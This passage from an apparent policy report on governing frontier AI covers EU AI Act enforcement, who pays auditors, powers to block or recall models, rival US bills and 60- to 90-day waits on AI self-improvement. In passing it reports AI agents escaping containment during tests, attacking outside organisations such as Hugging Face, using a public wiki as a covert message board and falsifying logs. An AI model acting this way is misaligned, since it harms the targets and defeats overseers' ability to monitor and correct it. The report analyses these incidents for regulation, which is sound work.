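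A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must demonstrate compliance by other means, while signatories benefit from "increased trust". Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act does require the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Signing the Code is voluntary, as signing the White House accord was, but a company that stays out of the Code still has a legal duty and must work out for itself how to meet it.

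The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The fine is based on turnover in the previous financial year. If Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter of 2026 merely matches the third quarter's, its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, so a fine in 2027 could reach about $1.5 billion. That is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation, but only about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at its latest rate. Using the previous year's turnover also makes the fine smaller relative to current revenue for a company growing this quickly.

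### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes that year as time for companies to work with the AI Office. Enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received one. Most of them were not already in informal contact with the office, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission can fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer.

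In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. A Commission spokesman would not say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen points out that the Act requires reports without undue delay, and that OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the agents weeks before the company confirmed the incident in public. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

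OpenAI and Anthropic had given the AI Office documents about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. The office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

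Unnamed people told Bloomberg that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission had only asked questions and was still assessing the replies.

Any investigation will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, because both companies' agents escaped during tests. If the exemption covers everything that happens in a laboratory, the Act doesn't apply when developers are most likely to discover that they can't control a model. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said that the incidents might still count as failures of risk assessment. That argument is strongest if the company later sold the model, because it had to assess the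 model's risks by the time of sale, and an escape is good evidence of how well it had understood them.

The AI Office is small for this work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, and Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three research and campaign groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results independently. Without that ability, officials have few ways to verify the many documents they receive under the Code.

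### Who pays the auditor

An outside auditor could do some of this checking, but one hired by the company has a reason to be lenient. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) raises this objection to OpenAI's June 2026 proposal that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The usual remedies are to change auditors regularly and to let someone other than the company choose them.

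An experiment in Gujarat, India, provides evidence that such remedies work. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state regulator to change this for a random group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and measured some of the pollution again as a check. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The researchers made all these changes together, so they could not tell which mattered most. The repeat measurements may be the hardest part to copy for AI, because no instrument can measure whether a model is trustworthy as one can measure smoke.

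Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, are the best-known example of what can go wrong when companies pay the outsiders who assess them. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, while its rival S&P charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did during those years, and that the difference disappeared once S&P also charged issuers. The official American inquiry into the financial crisis later found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

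The agencies' ratings also had legal weight, since banks could hold less capital against highly rated securities. Customers were paying partly for a legal advantage, as an AI developer would be if a favourable audit protected it from penalties. Ratings were easier to check than AI audits will be, because the agencies rated thousands of similar securities and anyone could eventually count how many had defaulted. AI auditors will examine a handful of companies for disasters that may never happen, so a careless auditor could keep a perfect record for years. However, METR has avoided taking payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes the agencies' most obvious conflict of interest.

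An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs its permission to access the model, and might lose that access after a harsh report. The field is so small that people who judge companies often have other ties to them. For example, Marius Hobbhahn, who sits on the EU's scientific panel, is a founder of Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI. The panel's members publish declarations of interest, which is a reasonable remedy when excluding everyone with a connection would exclude most experts.

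### Three kinds of assessor, or the government itself

| Assessor | Who pays | Who chooses | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Donors, in METR's case | The developer | The evaluator, subject to the developer's redactions |
| Federally funded research centres | The government | The government | The government |
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | Depends on the licence |
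| Government staff | The government | The government | The government |

Anthropic committed in September to embedded evaluators. Under Amodei's plan, they check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. They also examine training as well as finished models, so they could notice a problem months before a pre-release test. METR's work at Anthropic gives an early idea of what deep access can achieve. METR could publish its doubts about one of the company's risk judgments, but not much of its evidence on research speed.

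Amodei compares embedding outside evaluators in AI companies to banking, where officials sometimes work inside the banks they supervise. But an AI company that invites evaluators in voluntarily can also send them away, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors. Even supervisors with legal powers may act too late. The Federal Reserve found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors when it collapsed in 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. Embedded evaluators will face the same problem if their findings go only to managers who have reasons to wait.

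The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres do the assessments. The centres would avoid commercial pressure but not political pressure, because the government would pay for the assessment, choose the assessor and control the report.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019), published shortly before Jack Clark helped found Anthropic, proposes that licensed private verifiers compete for developers' business under government supervision. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and verifiers would compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve them. They might also compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did. To prevent this, the government has to be able to recognise a bad verifier and withdraw its licence, so it still needs its own experts.

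Khan asks why the government should not use those experts to assess the models directly. Licensing private assessors makes sense when there are too many products for officials to examine, but the United States has only about five frontier developers. Government assessment would avoid the conflict over payment and could probably start sooner. Direct assessment may become harder as models and internal uses multiply, and Khan accepts that a mix of public and private assessors could be reasonable. The government would also have to hire many of its experts from the companies, so it would need rules about their past and future employers.

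Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified evaluator, who would publish a review of its tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they had enough money and access. Publishing these reviews is an advantage over the White House accord's private audits. But the developer would still choose the evaluator, and could comply by choosing a single friendly one. Assigning evaluators at random from an approved list, as in Gujarat, would fix this at little cost.

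### What happened at Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers do some of its certification work. Boeing engineers, paid by the company, certify parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf. In 2018 and 2019, a flight-control system repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which crashed and killed 346 people. Boeing had made the system more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not understand the change.

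Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to sell the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the training proved necessary. A 2020 congressional report cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure. Congress then made it illegal for managers to interfere with these engineers and gave the FAA a say in appointing them.

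Boeing's experience is a warning about the internal safety teams that the White House accord requires, whose members also depend on their company for pay and careers. It applies less directly to embedded evaluators, who have another employer. Boeing's experience also shows why a regulator that delegates its checking must keep enough expertise to notice when a company's description of its product is out of date.

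Aviation had a large advantage over AI, however, because the FAA had decades of accident data and precise standards, including a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for a critical system. Boeing's engineers misapplied a mature method, while AI auditors would have to apply methods that are still being invented. Regulators could also ground every MAX until Boeing had repaired it, but nobody can recall an AI model once its weights are on thousands of private computers.

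### Standards written too early

Critics worry that setting standards early will write weak methods into law. Khan points out that evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself. Even good tests become outdated quickly. In about a year, AISI's expert hacking puzzles went from impossible for every model to mostly solvable for the best one. If a law had required developers to keep running those puzzles, officials would soon have learned very little from the results.

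The Code deals with this by requiring companies to use state-of-the-art methods rather than particular tests. Companies can then change their tests without waiting for a new law, but officials have to argue about what counts as state of the art. Someone also has to keep that definition up to date, and the companies know the most about the subject. Khan warns that a neutral law resting on benchmarks written by industry is in effect "an industry regime". Publishing the methods and consulting the public before each change would make it harder for industry to control the benchmarks, but would also slow the changes.

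Waiting for complete standards can also delay the rules that depend on them. The EU made its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, depend heavily on formal standards. The standards were late, and Cornelißen notes that the EU has postponed those rules until 2027 and 2028. The independent experts who wrote the Code for general-purpose models finished in about ten months, partly because companies already followed many of the practices. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with companies' public documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. This overlap makes the Code less likely to impose something unworkable, but it also means that careful companies had less to change.

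The more serious danger is that safety work becomes mere paperwork, and this can happen to safety cases too. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which should have identified the fire hazard. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards open, and the independent adviser had supported the work anyway.

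An AI developer could make the mistake of starting from its planned launch date and collecting arguments that support it. A reviewer is more likely to catch this by repeating some of the tests and trying to break the safeguards, as AISI does, than by only reading the file. Regulators can also choose what to standardise first. Engineers already know a good deal about protecting valuable files, keeping logs that an intruder cannot alter and telling others about a breach, so detailed rules on these would be unlikely to make flawed methods mandatory. For alignment, where the methods are still changing, it makes more sense to require developers to explain their evidence and let outsiders test it than to prescribe a passing score.

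## Legal power to block a model or slow its development

If an outside auditor concludes that a model is too dangerous to release, the developer can still release it unless the law gives someone the power to stop it. Governments can choose among powers of very different strength. These powers differ mainly in who has to prove that a model is safe or dangerous, and in what happens to the model while its safety is uncertain.

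### Six powers, from a notice to a licence

| Power | Who has to prove what | While the evidence is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Nobody; the company tells officials its plans | The release goes ahead |
| Fixed waiting period | Nobody | The company waits, then goes ahead |
| Court order | The government must persuade a judge that the model is dangerous | The release goes ahead, unless the judge orders a temporary halt |
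| Agency veto | The agency must give reasons, which a court may later review | The release goes ahead unless the agency objects |
| Recall | The agency must give reasons for withdrawing a model already in use | People keep using the model until the agency acts |
| Licensing | The company must persuade the agency that the model is safe enough | The model stays off the market |

A fixed waiting period is the easiest of these powers to enforce, because officials mostly have to check dates. Companies cannot lobby for a favourable decision, because officials don't make one. But the wait delays a safe model for as long as a dangerous one, and when it ends the company can proceed even if testers still have doubts.

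If the government needs a court order to block a model, it has to sue, and the model usually stays on sale during the case. If an agency can veto the model, the company has to sue, and the model usually stays off the market until the company wins. Frontier models lead the field for only a few months, so a year-long lawsuit largely settles the dispute in the company's favour if the model stays on sale, and in the government's favour if it doesn't.

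Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a developer that refuses. In the United States, export controls had a similar effect when they kept Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 19 days in June. The Commerce Department imposed them with an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence. The letter also covered Anthropic's Mythos models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes it as the first use of American export controls directly on model weights. The department can send such a letter without a hearing or a judge's approval.

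A recall does little once people have downloaded a model's weights. Regulators also tend to leave a product in use while they gather evidence. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, analysts at the US aviation regulator estimated that the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a repair. The regulator let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the repair, and a second crash killed 157 people about three months after the estimate.

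Licensing differs from a veto mainly in that a product stays blocked if officials do nothing. American drug law shows why this matters. Under a 1938 statute, a company could generally start selling a new medicine 60 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, could not prove that it was dangerous, but she repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. Congress ended automatic approval the next year, so a new medicine now stays off the market until the FDA approves it.

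### Two ways to be wrong

An authority can block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Better evidence reduces both errors, but without it, an authority can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. The burden of proof determines which error it will make when the evidence is weak.

Drug regulators can err by approving a harmful drug or by keeping out a useful one. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new medicines reaching American patients each year had fallen by more than half after a 1962 reform required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. Some of the missing drugs were probably useless, and companies may have been running out of easy discoveries. But patients who died for lack of a good medicine rarely knew that it could have existed, while anyone could see the birth defects that thalidomide had caused. Regulators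 who are blamed only for approving harmful drugs will be too cautious about approving new ones.

The hypothetical release from the discussion of externalities would bring $1.5 billion in total benefits but might cause $200 billion of harm. Blocking it would lose $1.5 billion if it were safe, while approving it would lose $198.5 billion after counting the benefits, about 132 times as much, if it led to disaster. The release was therefore a bad bargain for society if the chance of disaster was above 0.75%. If officials had to show that disaster was more likely than not before blocking a model, they would have to approve this one even at a 40% chance of disaster, when the expected harm would be $80 billion.

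A statute can avoid this result by requiring proof of a risk instead of proof that a disaster will probably happen. A surgeon can be certain that an operation kills one patient in fifty without knowing which patient will die. Similarly, a judge could be convinced that a model carries a 2% risk of disaster. But surgeons have records of thousands of operations, and nobody has a comparable record for AI disasters, so even the risk could be hard to prove.

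The size of the harm also matters. If a model could do at most $1 billion of property damage, releasing it would be worthwhile even if that damage were certain, provided that someone compensated the victims. The case for making developers prove safety is good when a model might kill thousands of people, but poor when the risk is of ordinary faults.

Briefly blocking a model is also much easier to undo than releasing one. A month's delay in the example costs society $0.375 billion, and the developer can start selling the next month if the model turns out to be safe. Legislators could therefore let officials stop a release quickly on modest evidence, but require much stronger evidence to keep the model off the market.

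### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in June

Both companies published proposals for federal law in June 2026. Anthropic wanted the government to have legal authority to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations whose developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Penalties would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

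Khan compares the proposal to aviation regulation because the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, powers this report calls a veto and a recall. But an aircraft maker has to show that a new design is safe before selling it, while under Anthropic's summary the government would have to identify the danger. The summary's word "deter" could also describe a weaker law, under which a company could release a dangerous model and pay the fine. Anthropic added that policymakers could start with a lighter approach and strengthen it as models and evaluators improved.

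OpenAI proposed that CAISI, the government's testing centre, evaluate every model before release. The evaluation would be compulsory, but CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. In effect, developers would have to give notice and wait for a limited time. The 1938 drug law was stronger because it let the FDA refuse a drug. Khan points out that the evaluation would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff to keep up with them. The proposal could still help, because officials who found a danger could warn the public and because it sets a condition for selling to the government.

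In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman supported stronger government powers, telling a Senate committee that he favoured a new agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. The 2026 proposal states that the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", but it would still let the developer decide whether to release a model that had done badly in its evaluation.

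### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

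*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that under the draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to make its case to a federal court. Outside evaluators would have to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. But the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not require the court to consider how the public might be harmed if it issued no order.

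| Company proposal | Who could stop a release | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | The government | Left for legislators to settle |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Nobody, on the strength of the evaluation | The release goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The release goes ahead |

The word "imminent" could weaken the power to block a model the most. Someone who used a model to design a biological weapon might need months to make it, so a lawyer could argue on the day of the model's release that no harm was imminent. By the time the danger was plainly imminent, a court order against the model would probably come too late. California's law uses the looser phrase "foreseeable and material", but only to decide what companies must report.

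Hashim argues that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. It would override several state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would also never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security and its coverage of containment failures and automated AI research.

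Anthropic's disputes with the Trump administration gave it a serious reason to want officials to convince a judge before acting, though a company that expected to be reckless might want the same. Protecting companies from arbitrary officials did not require such a heavy burden of proof. A judge can check that officials acted honestly and had reasonable evidence without deciding every technical question from scratch.

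Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft as the June framework put into legislative language. He added that it did not include everything the company wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Anthropic was asking for less than a bill already before Congress, which makes the draft harder to explain as the kind of compromise companies often make to get something passed.

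### The rival bills and the election

That bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Like Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act requires outside evaluators to assess frontier models and overrides state laws such as California's. But it sets requirements for who can evaluate models, while Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim also considers Anthropic's draft much weaker on blocking dangerous models.

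After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Another bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). Such an order would work as a recall, and because it depends on what a system could do, officials could issue it before the system caused any harm.

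Senators negotiated a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block certain unsafe models. Because this is an agency veto, a company would have to sue in federal court to challenge the decision, the reverse of Anthropic's draft. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

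In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that an independent body license the most advanced models. In September 2026, they were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

None of these bills had become law by early December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. John Thune and Ted Cruz, the Republicans who led the Senate talks, will lose the posts that let them schedule votes. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation.

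President Trump can still veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, which favours small government, Londono (2026) hopes that the threat of a veto will produce a light law that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. That outcome is plausible. A bill that required testing and gave the government a narrow power to block releases would have a better chance of becoming law than one that created a licensing system.

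Congressional committees can demand documents without the president's signature, so the 2026 midterms may bring more disclosure before they bring any power to block a model. The law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional investigations and advises companies to check that their voluntary promises match what they tell legislators (*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026)). Voters seem to want more than disclosure. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI, though "guardrails" could mean anything from a notice to a licence.

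### Amodei's five principles

All these bills deal mainly with finished models. Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November focuses more on what happens before release, because developers increasingly use their newest models to build the next ones. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* reports that in one open-ended safety research project, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers with a similar time budget achieved 23%. This suggests why a rule that applies only from release could come too late, though one project does not show that AI can run a laboratory.

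Amodei proposes that a law for companies at or near the frontier should contain five elements, which Parekh summarises:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess every frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block a release or an internal training run.
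3. **Embedded evaluators.** They check that safety practices work as the company describes them.
4. **A speed limit.** Developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before they use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency blocks the training or deployment of models that reach a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

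Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Computing power would be easier to measure, but limiting it would restrict a careful company as much as a careless one.

Parekh describes the power to block training, combined with capability thresholds, as close to a "license to train". This power goes much further than Anthropic's October draft, because it would let an agency stop a training run even when no disaster was imminent. Amodei also wants federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. Cimino said in October that some of Amodei's ideas were too new for the company to have put into legislative language, which reasonably explains a gap of six weeks. Whether the next bill Anthropic circulates contains the stronger powers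 will be a better test of its position.

In an essay the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as licensing does. But Parekh points out that they name no enforcer and no waiting period, so in practice each company would decide whether its own proof was good enough.

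### What a 60- to 90-day wait would do

A developer would not stop work during the wait. Its researchers would keep using the previous model, so they would lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. If research is *r* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *W* days delays progress by

*W* × (1 − 1/*r*)

| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
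|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old speed | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 54 days | 81 days |

By the same formula, Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait sets its research back seven days if a new model doubles the speed of that research. These figures assume that research speed depends only on the model. If a shortage of chips holds researchers back more than a shortage of ideas, a better model speeds them up less and the wait sets them back less.

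For small improvements, the table supports Häggström's complaint that such waits are far too short. The rule has more effect when models improve in larger steps, which is also when it is most needed. It also limits how quickly improvements can build on one another. If each model helps to build the next, 60-day waits allow at most about six successive models a year, and 90-day waits about four.

The 60-day wait may be more useful for inspecting models than for slowing progress. Even if it slows progress by only 20 days, evaluators get the full 60 days to examine a model before it helps write its successor's code. Without that inspection, a misaligned model could pass weaknesses on to later models. But 60 days is barely enough if some dangerous capabilities take two months to emerge, as one tester found with GPT-4.

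Developers could also get around the rule by making many small improvements, none large enough to count as "significantly more capable". Legislators could prevent this by requiring each new model to be compared with the last one that completed a wait. A harder problem is that safety work often makes models more useful too, since a model that follows instructions reliably is also a better researcher. If the law let developers use the new model for safety work during the wait, as Anthropic does, evaluators would have to judge whether each project was really for safety.

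### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. In June, Scientific American quoted a blunt version of this argument: "Elon Musk would never slow down." Yet when Amodei called in September for a slowdown, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis all backed the call within hours, Parekh reports. Agreeing in public is easy, though, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a small lead can make racing worthwhile even when both companies would do better by slowing down together.

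An agreement between AI companies could solve this problem, but it might be illegal. American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision by rivals to delay their products would probably draw scrutiny. A good motive may not protect them. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and AI companies would have to make a very similar argument.

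Competition regulators have good reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between companies. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had used technical cooperation to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. AI companies that agreed on a common level of safety might also do less to protect the public, since none would then gain by being safer than the others.

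Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Companies can lawfully announce their own waiting periods and hope that rivals independently follow, or lobby together for a law that binds them all. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements whose members gain a defence against competition claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. But according to Parekh, Washington dismissed the September proposal as a hoax, so companies could not count on the government to sponsor an agreement. A law requiring a 60-day wait would be the simplest solution, because companies could comply without making an agreement with anyone.

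### Checking that companies comply

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. To check whether a company is observing a waiting period, the evaluators could examine records of which models its research agents used and which computers ran them. Since agents have falsified their logs before, evaluators would need copies of these records that neither the agents nor the company could alter.

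A ban on training is easier to check than a ban on using a finished model for research. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips running for weeks, and a data centre that large is hard to hide from someone who sees its electricity bills. Research with a finished model needs far fewer chips and may run on computers that are also serving customers.

Evaluators would also need to agree on when a model is significantly more capable than the last. Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure based on perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. A single number is easy to write into law, but a model could become much better at hacking while predicting ordinary text about as well as before.

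Rivals will keep waiting only if they find out quickly about any cheating. Unlike METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic's research speed, a report on compliance need not reveal a company's methods. An evaluator could state each month whether the company had complied.

### The employees' letter and the case for a full halt

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many AI employees own shares in their companies and would gain from faster growth, which makes their request somewhat more credible. But the signers asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown, so people who disagree about when to stop can all support the request.

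Anthropic took a similar position in June, which saanyaojha's *The Capitalist's Conscience* summarises as wanting the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development in a way that companies and countries could verify. By November, Amodei was calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

Häggström wants a halt now. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. Slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour would not make the driver safe, he argues, so the driver should stop. Senator Bernie Sanders has also called for pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence, Newsweek reports.

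The comparison is persuasive if going slower reveals nothing about where the edge is. Amodei thinks it does reveal something. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. Current models show plenty of it, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. But if today's models are so useful for research, scientists could study them just as well during a halt. His argument supports continuing development only if scientists will learn something from the next generation that they cannot learn from today's models.

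The practical objections to a halt are stronger. Every capable developer would have to stop, including those in countries that might refuse inspections, and someone would have to decide when development could resume. Without conditions for ending it, a halt could last until a government broke it. Capability thresholds provide such a condition, because a company can continue development once it proves that its safeguards work. If no company could prove that, the thresholds would amount to a halt. How much Amodei's and Häggström's positions differ in practice therefore depends on how much proof the agency demands.

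Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stronger laws, but considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate". A law that let each company decide what counts as a matching gain in safety would deserve the same criticism.

### Objections to giving officials this power

Officials know much less about frontier models than the people who build them. Putting the burden of proof on the developer helps, because officials then have to judge an argument instead of producing their own, but they still need enough experts to recognise a bad argument. If a small agency runs a licensing system, safe models will wait in a queue, but if the law lets companies proceed when a deadline passes, dangerous models may get through. A sensible compromise would be to approve a model automatically if it scored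 low on a quick risk test, and to require an explicit decision on any model that scored high.

Delay also leads to deaths and lost income. Under the waiting period that Amodei proposes, a company could sell its new model immediately, so patients, doctors and businesses would feel the delay only when the next model arrived. Suppose that a 60-day wait delayed all medical progress by 30 days and that every death in the meantime was preventable. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 5.1 million people would die because of the wait. The true number would be far lower, because AI could not prevent every death and older models would still be available. Even at 5.1 million deaths, the wait would save more lives on average than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Nobody can show whether it would. A wait that ended early when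 evaluators found nothing wrong would do less harm.

The danger of political abuse is harder to dismiss, because the government has already used its powers against a company that opposed it. A president who could block any model might demand that a developer drop its limits on military use or make its chatbot more flattering to the government. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. The process could require the agency to publish its criteria, explain its decisions in writing and consider only safety.

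Officials can already take a model off the market with a letter, so refusing to pass a law would not protect companies from this kind of abuse. Anthropic's October draft would have protected developers by allowing suspensions only through a federal court. Congress could keep that protection while requiring less proof at the start. For example, an agency could stop a release for 14 days on reasonable evidence of a catastrophic risk, and would then have to persuade a judge to extend the order. A dishonest official could still cost a company two weeks of sales, which is less than Anthropic lost in June.

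## Making companies pay for the harm they cause

Liability law requires a company to compensate people for harm it is legally responsible for. The developer still decides whether to release a model, but a bad decision becomes more expensive. A developer that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to run another month of tests, even if no official understands the model well enough to ask for them. The developer loses that reason if victims can't prove who harmed them or if it can't pay.

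### What a victim has to prove

In the United States, judges developed most of this law state by state, and it applies to AI developers without a new statute. A claimant can usually choose among three rules.

| Rule | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty with an AI model |
|---|---|---|
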